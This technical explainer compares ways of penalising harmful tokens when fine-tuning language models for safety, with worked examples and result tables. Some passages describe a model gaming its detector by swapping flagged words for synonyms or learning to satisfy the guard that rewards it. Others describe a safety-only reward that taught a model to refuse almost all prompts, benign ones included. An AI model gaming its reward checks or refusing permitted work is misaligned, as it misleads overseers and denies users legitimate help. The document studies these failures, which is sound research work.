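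Sean Welleck and colleagues, who introduced unlikelihood training in 2020, used it more selectively. They wanted to stop models from repeating themselves, so their basic version penalised words that had already appeared in the text. At the same position, an ordinary likelihood term raised the probability of the correct next word, which gave the model a replacement for the penalised words.

### Where the removed probability goes

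The log-probability penalty does less damage to grammar, but its loss has no minimum. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes log p from −4.6 to −9.2, and the gradient on the token's logit approaches its maximum of 1 as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability long after the token has stopped being a problem.

The removed probability has to go to other tokens. Both penalties raise the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the model's favourite alternatives gain most. The table below shows some invented candidates for the word after "Yes, doubling the dose is". Each column applies one update of size 4 directly to the logits, using the log-probability penalty:

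| Next word | Before | Penalise "safe" | Penalise "safe" and reward "dangerous" | Penalise "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| fine | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| dangerous | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| harmless | 0.001 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Penalising "safe" mostly shifts probability to "fine", which is just as bad. Rewarding "dangerous" with the same strength solves this, because at a single position the effects of the reward and the penalty on all other logits cancel exactly.

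The last column shows a less obvious danger, which is that penalising one wrong word can make another more likely. The model would almost never write "harmless", but the penalty still pushes it down with a strength of 0.999, and most of the compensating upward push goes to "safe". Unlikelihood would push "harmless" down with a strength of only 0.001 and change almost nothing.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It mainly happens with a fixed collection of answers, which may contain words the model would not have chosen. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), a paper on learning from groups of failed answers, cites earlier evidence that weakening the penalties can help with such data.

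Sampling new answers reduces the danger, because the model writes "harmless" only about once in 1,000 attempts. The average push on a token in a given context is then p × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This is 0.001 for "harmless", 0.09 for a comma with a probability of 0.90 and 0.24 for "Yes", so rare words and fixed grammar are both pushed only a little. This may help explain why GRPO can train a model while penalising every token, whereas CUT without its detector could not.

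Another solution is a loss with a lowest value. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimization (NPO) in 2024 to make models forget particular training data. It resembles DPO without the preferred answer:

loss = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss cannot fall below 0. Its push on each token is (1 − p) × 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). The factor 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β) starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. When the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, the factor is 0.18 with β at 1 and 0.89 with β at 0.1. NPO reduces the penalty only after the answer's probability has fallen, so its first update would still push hard on "harmless".

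### Likelihood displacement

A real update changes the model's weights, not just the logits at one position. The model uses the same weights in every context, so penalising a bad answer can also lower the probability of a good one. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It was already known in DPO, and Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

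Deng and colleagues used mathematics questions and three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled eight answers and, if some were right and some wrong, applied one GRPO update. They then measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question. Some correct answers barely gained, and others became less likely, even though the update was supposed to reinforce them. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, many of these answers gained several times as much.

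The wrong answers to the affected questions tended to be nearly right. Some had a mistake only in the last step, and others had the correct result in the wrong format. Penalising them therefore also penalised a lot of correct work.

The mathematics of the model's last layer shows why shared tokens matter. This layer computes the logits by multiplying a matrix by the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the context. If training penalises a bad token through this matrix alone, the log-probability of a good token elsewhere falls by about

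step size × α × similarity of the two hidden states

The similarity is the inner product of the hidden states, which is large when the contexts resemble each other. α is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. Each error is a list with one entry per candidate token. The entry is 1 minus the model's probability for the token that appears at that position in the answer, and the negative of the model's probability for every other candidate.

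Suppose the first token of the dose answer has probabilities of 0.60 for "Yes", 0.30 for "No" and 0.10 for "Maybe". The errors are (0.40, −0.30, −0.10) for the bad answer's "Yes" and (−0.60, 0.70, −0.10) for the good answer's "No". Their α is −0.44, so penalising "Yes" makes "No" more likely, as it should.

"Doubling" follows the opening in both answers. Suppose it has a probability of 0.50 each time and "taking" has the other 0.50. Then α is +0.50, and penalising "doubling" in the bad answer also makes it less likely in the good one. For a comma at 0.90 with one alternative, α is only 0.02. The log-probability penalty therefore does most of its unintended damage to uncertain content words that good and bad answers share, not to punctuation.

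### Reducing the penalty on shared tokens

Deng and colleagues use this calculation to decide which tokens to protect. For each token in a wrong answer, they add up α times the similarity over every token in every correct answer to the same question. They call this sum the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). A high score means that penalising the token would badly damage the correct answers.

To set the threshold, they calculate how strongly the tokens of each correct answer support the correct answers in the group, average this over the answer's tokens and take the lowest average. Tokens in wrong answers that score above the threshold keep only part of their penalty:

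new advantage = 2 × |0.5 − success rate| × old advantage

In the earlier group, three of the four answers to the dose question were good, so the success rate is 0.75 and the multiplier is 0.5. If "doubling" scored above the threshold, its advantage would change from −1.73 to −0.87, while "Yes" would keep the full penalty. If the success rate were 0.5, the protected tokens would get no penalty.

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a wrong answer about odd prime numbers lost a mark for leaving 29 out of its final list. The highest scores fell on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the solution. But the rule could also protect a harmful word that appears in a good answer. "Safe" in the bad dose answer may get a positive contribution from "safe" in "No, doubling the dose is not safe", even though the contexts differ.

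The likelihood tests support the choice of tokens. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties from the selected tokens, the correct answers gained more log-probability than with GRPO on every question shown. Removing penalties from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. The effect on accuracy is less certain. The figures below are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

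| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.72% | 12.66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 26.96% | 28.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.14% | 41.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.80% | 39.60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.88% | 36.30% |

All five differences favour NTHR, but they depend heavily on small tests. Each model gave one answer per problem, and the average gives equal weight to sets of 30 AIME problems, 40 AMC problems and three larger sets. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.67 points, which is most of the 0.80-point gain in the third row. For the 3-billion-parameter model, NTHR solved six more AIME and AMC problems than GRPO but did worse on two of the three larger sets.

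Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with no penalties, which reduced average accuracy to 39.84%, and with the multiplier applied to every token in the wrong answers, which gave 40.00%. So weakening penalties everywhere did not reproduce the gain. But the random-token test measured only likelihood, not accuracy. NTHR takes only about 22 of the 522 seconds in each training step.

### Penalising only half of the tokens

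Rewards from good answers normally offset many undeserved penalties. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026), a study of token updates under GRPO and similar methods, finds that tokens in failed answers mostly do not become less likely. Compared with training on successful answers alone, GRPO makes much smaller changes to template and formatting tokens, presumably because successful and failed answers share them.

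This protection disappears when a method uses GRPO only for its penalties. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has this problem because it trains on questions without known answers. It samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common result as correct and trains the model to imitate a teacher on the answers that agree with it. Answers that disagree get a GRPO penalty. The most common result is often wrong, but most of the answers that disagree with it are wrong too, so it is usually correct to penalise them.

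Even so, a wrong answer contains correct steps, and no GRPO reward offsets the penalties on them. Wang and colleagues cite *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) for this problem of false penalties. Their solution is to give each token in a penalised answer the score

s = −log p × (1 − H)

and to penalise only the half with the highest scores. H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the answer. A token scores highest if it was unlikely at a position where the model strongly favoured another token. For example, if the model was almost sure of "dose" but happened to write a token with a probability of 0.001, that token would score nearly 6.9.

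The dose answer contains a different kind of error. "Yes" and "safe" were likely tokens at positions where the model had real alternatives. If H is 0.84 for "Yes", 0.79 for "safe", 0.36 for "is" and 0.15 for the comma, their scores are 0.08, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.09. With "doubling" at the maximum H of 1, "the" at 0, and "dose" and the full stop at 0.15, the mask would penalise "is", the comma, "dose" and the full stop, and spare both harmful words. In a long answer, most tokens have a probability close to 1 and a score close to 0, so "Yes" and "safe" would probably be in the top half, along with many harmless tokens.

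Removing the mask lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on three sets of competition problems, from 46.5% to 45.4%, from 31.6% to 29.5% and from 54.7% to 50.0%. This test compares the mask only with no mask, so it doesn't show whether a random half of the tokens would have worked as well. The formula selects unlikely tokens at confident positions for the penalty, but Wang and colleagues in places describe the mask as removing exactly those tokens, so the code is worth checking before trying to reproduce the result.

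### Choosing how to apply the penalty

A hard mask penalises only the flagged tokens, while graded weights penalise every token, some more than others. With the earlier detector that had 49% precision, a hard mask puts 49% of the total penalty on harmful tokens. If flagged tokens instead get twice the penalty of the others, that share is about 9%, compared with 5% when all tokens are penalised equally.

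Graded weights are still the safer choice with an unreliable detector, because they preserve most of the cancellation between rewards in good answers and penalties in bad ones. A hard mask breaks this cancellation, because a comma in a good answer still gets a reward, but a comma in a bad answer gets no penalty unless the detector flags it. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) uses graded weights to train models that answer questions about images. In failed answers, it gives smaller penalties to tokens that fit the correct result and larger penalties to tokens that fit the wrong one.

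The best loss depends on where the answers come from. For a fixed collection, unlikelihood is a reasonable choice if a detector first removes the tokens the model is nearly certain of. Unlikelihood pushes a flagged token down less as it becomes rarer, and has almost no effect on tokens the model would never write. For newly sampled answers, the log-probability penalty works well because rare tokens seldom appear in the data, but it still needs a limit.

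GRPO sets that limit by clipping the probability ratio that multiplies each token's advantage. In a bad answer, the penalty stops lowering a token's probability once this ratio falls below a set value, typically 0.8, so "safe" could fall from 0.70 to about 0.56. The limit applies only to the current batch of answers. The next batch starts from the new probability, so ten such reductions would leave "safe" at about 0.08.

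Ordinary clipping does not limit the penalty on a token whose probability has risen since the model wrote it. Suppose the model wrote a token with a probability of 0.01, and other updates have since raised it to 0.20. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 20, so an advantage of −1.73 becomes −34.6. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a method for training robots, uses dual clipping to limit the product to three times the advantage, or −5.2 here. Beyond that limit, this occurrence of the token contributes no gradient.

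GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, so some methods add a fixed penalty. According to *NGRPO* (2025), this can destabilise training. *NGRPO* instead adds an imaginary answer with the highest possible score to the group. If four real answers score 0 and the imaginary one scores 1, GRPO's formula gives each real answer an advantage of −0.5. But the imaginary answer has no tokens to reinforce, so training still penalises the failed answers without reinforcing a correct one.

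It is therefore worth having a real good answer for every penalised one. In a test of TTPO on AIME 2026 problems, training only on the answers that agreed with the majority raised accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7%, and adding the penalties raised it to 48.9%. Most of the gain came from training on the majority answers, but the penalties also helped, as they did in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where removing them from GRPO lowered accuracy.

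Many training programs add a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. This can limit accidental damage, but it also resists the intended correction. Suppose training lowers "safe" from 0.70 to 0.05 and accidentally lowers the comma from 0.90 to 0.85. If the other candidates keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is 0.96 at "safe" and 0.012 at the comma, so the intended change is penalised almost 80 times as heavily as the accidental one. It would be better to apply the penalty only to unflagged tokens, although this depends on a reliable detector. A KL penalty also cannot repair bad token scores, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with one of their failed variants.

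The safest first attempt seems to combine newly sampled answers, moderate graded weights, clipping and at least one good answer per question. A developer can move towards a hard mask if checks show that the detector rarely flags harmless tokens.

### Signs of trouble during training

Reward is a poor early warning of training collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed models as they learned to answer questions with a search engine. At first, the reward rose while the log-probability of correct answers stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, that log-probability fell slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

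By step 140 of this experiment, about 60% of the wrong answers started with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search. Penalising these answers also made the good first search less likely. As the model became less confident, the penalties had a stronger effect, which lowered its confidence further. The model eventually began its answers with random tokens. Answer length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant before the collapse, so neither would have revealed the problem.

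The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when the total log-probability of one of the model's actions, such as a search query, has fallen. The penalty applies only to the tokens responsible for the fall. The reported relative improvements over GRPO are 45.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and 37.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of these gains comes from avoiding a training collapse, so a run that was already stable would probably benefit less.

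A developer can watch for similar problems by keeping a fixed set of good answers outside the training data and measuring their log-probability at regular intervals. The table combines the signs from these experiments with those that follow from the formulas:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers stop becoming more likely while reward rises | Penalties on tokens they share with bad answers | Reduce those penalties with NTHR, or add a term like LLDS |
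| Uncertainty about the next token rises faster and faster | Penalties are spreading probability over many tokens | Return to an earlier version of the model and weaken all penalties |
| Gradients suddenly grow | Very unlikely tokens or large probability ratios | Use dual clipping, exclude very unlikely tokens and sample new answers more often |
| The loss keeps falling far below zero | A log-probability penalty without a limit | Clip it, or switch to unlikelihood or NPO |
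| The loss becomes infinite | Unlikelihood on tokens with a probability near 1 | Exclude those tokens and calculate in higher precision |
| Commas, endings or formatting disappear | The detector flags harmless tokens | Read the flags again and replace the hard mask with graded weights |
| "Safe" disappears but "fine" takes its place | The penalty has no correct replacement | Add a good answer and check the whole claim, not one word |

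The last problem can also make the model look safer than it is. If the detector flags "safe" but not "fine", the model can switch words, and the number of flags falls while the answers stay dangerous. *RLVP* (2026), which combines penalties for individual actions with a reward for the final result, bases its penalties on fixed, checkable rules instead of a learned score, and makes resistance to gaming one of its design principles. It is hard to write such a rule for whether a claim about a medicine is dangerous, so a judge that played no part in training should read a sample of the new answers.

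## Testing whether targeted penalties are worth the effort

A fair test of targeted penalties changes only where the penalty falls and keeps everything else, including the total penalty, the same. Suppose a developer penalises only "Yes" and "safe" in the bad dose answer, and the trained model turns out safer than one trained with a uniform penalty. The improvement may come from the detector's choice of tokens, or from the smaller total penalty, since the targeted run penalised six fewer tokens. If the smaller total is the cause, a weaker uniform penalty might have worked just as well.

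### Comparisons that isolate location

Let the targeted run put a penalty of 1 on "Yes" and on "safe". Four other runs, with the same questions and the same good answers, help to explain any improvement:

| Comparison run | Penalty on the eight tokens | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty, retuned | Whichever equal value works best | The first uniform penalty had the wrong strength |
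| Same total, spread evenly | 0.25 each | A smaller total penalty is better |
| Same number of random tokens | 1 on each of two random tokens | Penalising only a few tokens helps, whichever they are |
| Good answers only | 0 each | The good answers did all the work |

Three of these runs differ only in the strength of a uniform penalty, so a single series of strengths from 0 to 1 covers them. The targeted penalty and DPO should get the same amount of tuning. If a developer tries twenty settings for the targeted penalty and only the default for DPO, the targeted penalty may score higher by luck.

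A log-probability penalty pushes less on likely tokens, so random tokens may get a different total push from the flagged ones. The total is 0.70 for "Yes" and "safe" but averages 0.44 for a random pair. Drawing random tokens with similar probabilities to the flagged ones removes this difference. Short answers are also a poor test, because random tokens often overlap with the harmful ones: 46% of random pairs from the dose answer include "Yes" or "safe". In a 200-token answer with 10 harmful tokens, 10 random tokens include an average of 0.5 harmful ones. For graded weights, shuffling the weights within each answer gives the same kind of comparison as choosing random tokens.

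*Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) describes a way to protect a model's safety during fine-tuning by preserving its original behaviour on safety-related tokens. Doing the same for randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, perhaps because any constraint that preserves the original model helps to preserve its safety. Someone who compared the method only with ordinary fine-tuning would have attributed this benefit to the choice of tokens.

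In the PACT experiment by Wang and colleagues, it clearly mattered which tokens were banned. Banning the safety tokens made the attacks succeed more often, while banning 50 random tokens left their success rate almost unchanged, at 34.0%. However, this experiment changed the model's outputs directly and involved no training.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) includes a random baseline that developers can copy, although it selects tokens from the user's instruction, not from the answer. Every method may choose half of the instruction's tokens, up to 15. The same programs then rewrite the instruction around the chosen tokens and generate a response, so only the choice of tokens differs. The random baseline uses one fixed seed, so a developer copying it should repeat the draw with several seeds to see how much the result varies.

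CUT still needs a test of this kind. Its failed run without the detector shows that unrestricted unlikelihood fails, but not that CUT flagged the right tokens, since any rule that exempted nearly certain tokens might have prevented the failure. A better test would keep CUT's loss and the number of flags in each answer, but move the flags to random tokens whose probability under praise is below 1/λ, the only tokens CUT can flag.

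Even this test would change two things at once. CUT reinforces unflagged tokens, so moving a flag from the harmful word "safe" to the harmless word "doubling" would penalise "doubling" and also train the model to write "safe". A second pair of runs could separate these effects by leaving the unflagged tokens of bad answers out of the loss.

Wu, Hu and colleagues made an early comparison of this type in their 2023 work on fine-grained human feedback. To make a model less toxic, they used one toxicity classifier in two ways. One version of the model received a single score at the end of its text, and another received the change in the score after each sentence. The second became less toxic. The changes add up to the final score apart from a constant, so both versions got nearly the same total from the same source. But the second also got its rewards earlier, so testing whether the rewards'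 positions mattered would require comparing it with a version whose score was divided evenly among the sentences. In their question-answering experiments, the detailed labels contained information that the preferences lacked, so those results are weaker evidence about location.

### Weighting DPO with a harm detector

Li and colleagues, who built the Streaming Content Monitor, used its scores in a direct test of token penalties for safety. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safeguards, and trained it on preferences from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. One version used ordinary DPO. The other gave each token of the rejected answer a weight s, the monitor's score for that token:

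r(preferred) = β × Σ log[ π(token) ÷ π_ref(token) ]

r_s(rejected) = β × Σ s × log[ π(token) ÷ π_ref(token) ]

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r_s(rejected) )

If s is 1 for every token, this is ordinary DPO. A token with an s of 0 gets no penalty.

Suppose the monitor gives "safe" a score of 0.9, "doubling" 0.6, "dose" 0.5, "Yes" 0.2, "is" 0.1 and the other three tokens 0.05 each. These add up to 2.45 instead of 8, so the total penalty falls by about 70% relative to the reward for the good answer. A fair baseline would give every token in the rejected answer a weight of 0.31, but the comparison lacks one. Li and colleagues also used a β of 0.05 for the weighted version and 0.1 for ordinary DPO. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model, which could itself change the results.

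GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harmful answers. It also rated helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations:

| Measure | Before training | DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Pornographic content | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Insults | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral behaviour | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
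| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Helpfulness | 6.86 | 5.61 | 5.42 |

The average score across the eight kinds of harm is 3.47 out of 10 for DPO and 4.19 for the weighted version. Emotional harm accounts for 80% of this difference, and without it the averages would be 3.60 and 3.76. On physical harm, the category closest to the dose example, ordinary DPO raised the score by 1.80 points and the weighted version did not raise it. In crime, privacy and immoral behaviour, which appear only in the paper's appendix, no version reached 2.

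Li and colleagues do not give the number of prompts, but their averages are consistent with 9 to 14 per category. If the emotional harm category had ten, its gain of 4.60 would mean that at least six answers improved, so one lucky answer can't explain it. The lead in social bias would amount to a single point on one of 14 answers.

Both kinds of training lowered the model's helpfulness score by more than a point, and token weighting lowered it slightly more than DPO did. Li and colleagues call the two helpfulness scores comparable. They did not measure refusals, so the weighted model may have become less harmful partly by refusing more often. They describe this use of the monitor as "preliminary and not extensive", and one judge model gave all the ratings. The result is a reason to run a larger test, with β and the total penalty held equal.

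When training the monitor itself, Li and colleagues did include a baseline that labelled every token of a harmful answer as harmful, without locating the harm. This monitor reached an average F1 of 95.38 for whole answers, which was higher than the monitors trained with either of the location methods they rejected and within 2.53 points of the one trained on part-of-speech labels. Inaccurate location labels can therefore be worse than none, at least for judging whole answers.

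### Learning only from the safe parts of an answer

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) studies companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Some of the training answers may be harmful, whether by accident or by design. The simple defence is to run a guard over the data and discard each answer it flags. An alternative, STAR-DSS, keeps every answer but runs the guard repeatedly on the text so far, adding a few words each time. If s is the guard's probability that the text is safe, each token in the latest segment has the loss

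s × (−log p) + (1 − s) × λ × KL divergence from the original model

The model therefore imitates safe segments and stays close to its original behaviour in unsafe ones. This avoids the instability of an unlimited penalty, but it can't correct the original model's mistakes. If the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.70 before training, the KL term would hold it near 0.70.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with IBM's Granite Guardian as the guard and GPT-4o as the judge. In one test, all the training answers were harmful. In the other, the data contained mathematics problems, harmful answers and safe answers in a ratio of 9 to 1 to 1. HEx-PHI and AdvBench are sets of harmful prompts, and the figures for them are the shares of safe answers:

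| Method | Harmful data: HEx-PHI | Harmful data: AdvBench | Mixed data: HEx-PHI | Mixed data: AdvBench | Mixed data: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4.85% | 3.27% | 73.94% | 89.50% | 34.95% |
| Constrain the first five tokens | 35.76% | 51.54% | 44.55% | 77.50% | 7.96% |
| Discard flagged answers | 56.36% | 79.23% | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 89.42% | 86.06% | 97.50% | 35.10% |

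STAR-DSS was the safest method in both tests. It beat discarding flagged answers by 10 to 16 percentage points on the harmful data but by only about 3 on the mixed data. The method in the second row fixes the location in advance, using a strong KL penalty to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. It was less safe than discarding flagged answers in both tests, and the model trained with it learned little mathematics.

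STAR-DSS's large lead on harmful data is weak evidence that locating harmful tokens helps. The guard's average score stayed near 0 throughout these answers, so STAR-DSS treated most of their tokens alike. Much of its advantage may come from the KL term, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, whereas discarding an answer provides no training signal. Locating harmful tokens could still have helped with the 3% of harmful answers that the guard missed, if the guard rated parts of them as unsafe.

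A simple control would keep the KL term but set the segment length to that of the whole answer, so that every token receives the guard's score for the complete answer. The main results do not include this run.

Locating the harmful text helps more clearly when the guard misjudges the whole answer. Adding a reassuring ending to each harmful answer raised the share the guard missed from 3% to 34%, and the AdvBench result for discarding answers fell from 79.23% to 14.81%. The guard's score for the text so far stayed low until the ending began, and a model trained on these answers with STAR-DSS still rejected a harmful request in the example shown. Switching to a guard that missed 18% of the unaltered harmful answers lowered the safety score by 22.88 points for discarding answers and by 3.84 for STAR-DSS. Segment scores therefore seem most useful when answers are only partly harmful or the guard's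 verdicts are unreliable.

### What a better whole-answer reward achieves

A developer can also train a model to earn better verdicts without locating the harmful tokens. The Qwen team did this with Qwen3-4B, using its guard for complete answers as the judge. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team kept only the prompts that produced both safe and unsafe answers. The training algorithm, GSPO, compares the answers to the same prompt with each other, much as GRPO does.

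The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. The first considers only safety. It is 1 if the guard finds both the answer and any written reasoning safe, and 0 otherwise. The second also uses h, a helpfulness score from another reward model:

reward = the smaller of −10 and h, if the answer or reasoning is unsafe

reward = the smaller of −5 and h, if the answer is a refusal

reward = h, otherwise

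Suppose the model answers the dose question four times, once with the false claim, once with a refusal to discuss medicines and twice with a useful warning. The safety-only reward gives these answers 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the advantages are −1.73 for the false claim and +0.58 for each of the others. Training therefore reinforces the refusal as much as the warnings. If h is 3 for the warnings and above −5 for the other two answers, the second reward gives −10, −5, 3 and 3. The advantages become −1.40, −0.50, +0.95 and +0.95, so training now favours the warnings over the refusal.

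The results show the same pattern. These figures are for the model's non-thinking mode, in which it answers without writing out its reasoning first:

| Measure | Before training | Safety-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard v2 | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
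| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 19.1% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 41.7% | 42.0% | 40.8% |

The safety-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe, mainly by teaching it to refuse nearly every prompt in the safety test. Its scores in mathematics, programming and science hardly changed. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and it is unclear from the report whether the refusal rate covers all of them. If it does, the model must have refused about 135 benign prompts even if it refused every harmful one. With the combined reward, the model scored 1.9 points lower on WildGuard's safety measure but almost never refused.

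The Qwen team did not train a version with token penalties, so these experiments do not show that locating the harmful tokens is unnecessary. The results can't be compared directly with those of token-weighted DPO, which used a different model and different tests. Still, a targeted method would have to perform very well to beat the Qwen team's results. A useful next experiment would keep the combined reward and use the scores from Qwen3Guard-Stream to adjust each token's advantage. A control run would shuffle the same adjustments within each answer.

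It makes sense to correct the reward first and then test whether locating the harmful tokens adds anything. Even with a detector added, the safety-only reward would still treat a refusal and a useful warning as equally good.

### What to measure

The main measure is how often the trained model gives harmful answers to new prompts. The choice of judge can matter more than the method. After training with the combined reward, WildGuard rated 1.9% of the answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. A targeted method should therefore beat its baselines according to at least two judges not used in training, and people should check a sample of the cases on which the judges disagree. Results should also cover each kind of harm separately, since an average would hide the lack of progress on physical harm in Li and colleagues' test.

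Detecting small differences takes many prompts. A safety rate of 98% measured on 2,000 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, while a refusal rate of 5% measured on 210 prompts has a margin of about 3 points. These margins account only for variation due to the choice of prompts, so the developer should also repeat each training run with several random seeds.

Testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts, including some that resemble dangerous ones. For the dose example, these might ask what to do after accidentally taking two tablets, or why the label warns against doubling the dose. A model that has learned to avoid the whole subject would fail on these prompts but look safe in any test that contains only harmful ones.

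Tests of retained ability should include tasks unrelated to the penalty and cover every mode in which people will use the model. In the Qwen experiment, the combined reward lowered the GPQA score by 0.9 points in non-thinking mode but by 4.7 points, from 55.9% to 51.2%, when the model reasoned first. An average over all tasks could hide such a loss. The tests should also include full-length answers, because accuracy in some earlier experiments fell only when answers were long.

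Developers also need to check whether the model has merely reworded the harm. They can count how many of the answers that an independent judge calls harmful contain a flagged token. If the detector flags 90 out of 100 such answers before training and only 50 afterwards, more of the remaining harm is in words the detector doesn't recognise. For a known error, developers can add up the probabilities of "safe", "fine", "harmless" and their synonyms after "doubling the dose is". The penalty has worked only if the total falls. The Qwen team left its own guard out of the safety tests for a similar reason, since a model can learn to satisfy the guard that rewards it.

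The last measure is cost, which includes labelling, training the detector, running it and tuning the penalty. A guard that rereads the text after every five words needs 60 passes for a 300-word answer instead of one. If a detector doubles the cost of each answer, the uniform baseline should get twice as many answers. If the targeted penalty does better than the baseline with equal numbers of answers but worse at equal cost, the developer should drop the detector and sample more answers.
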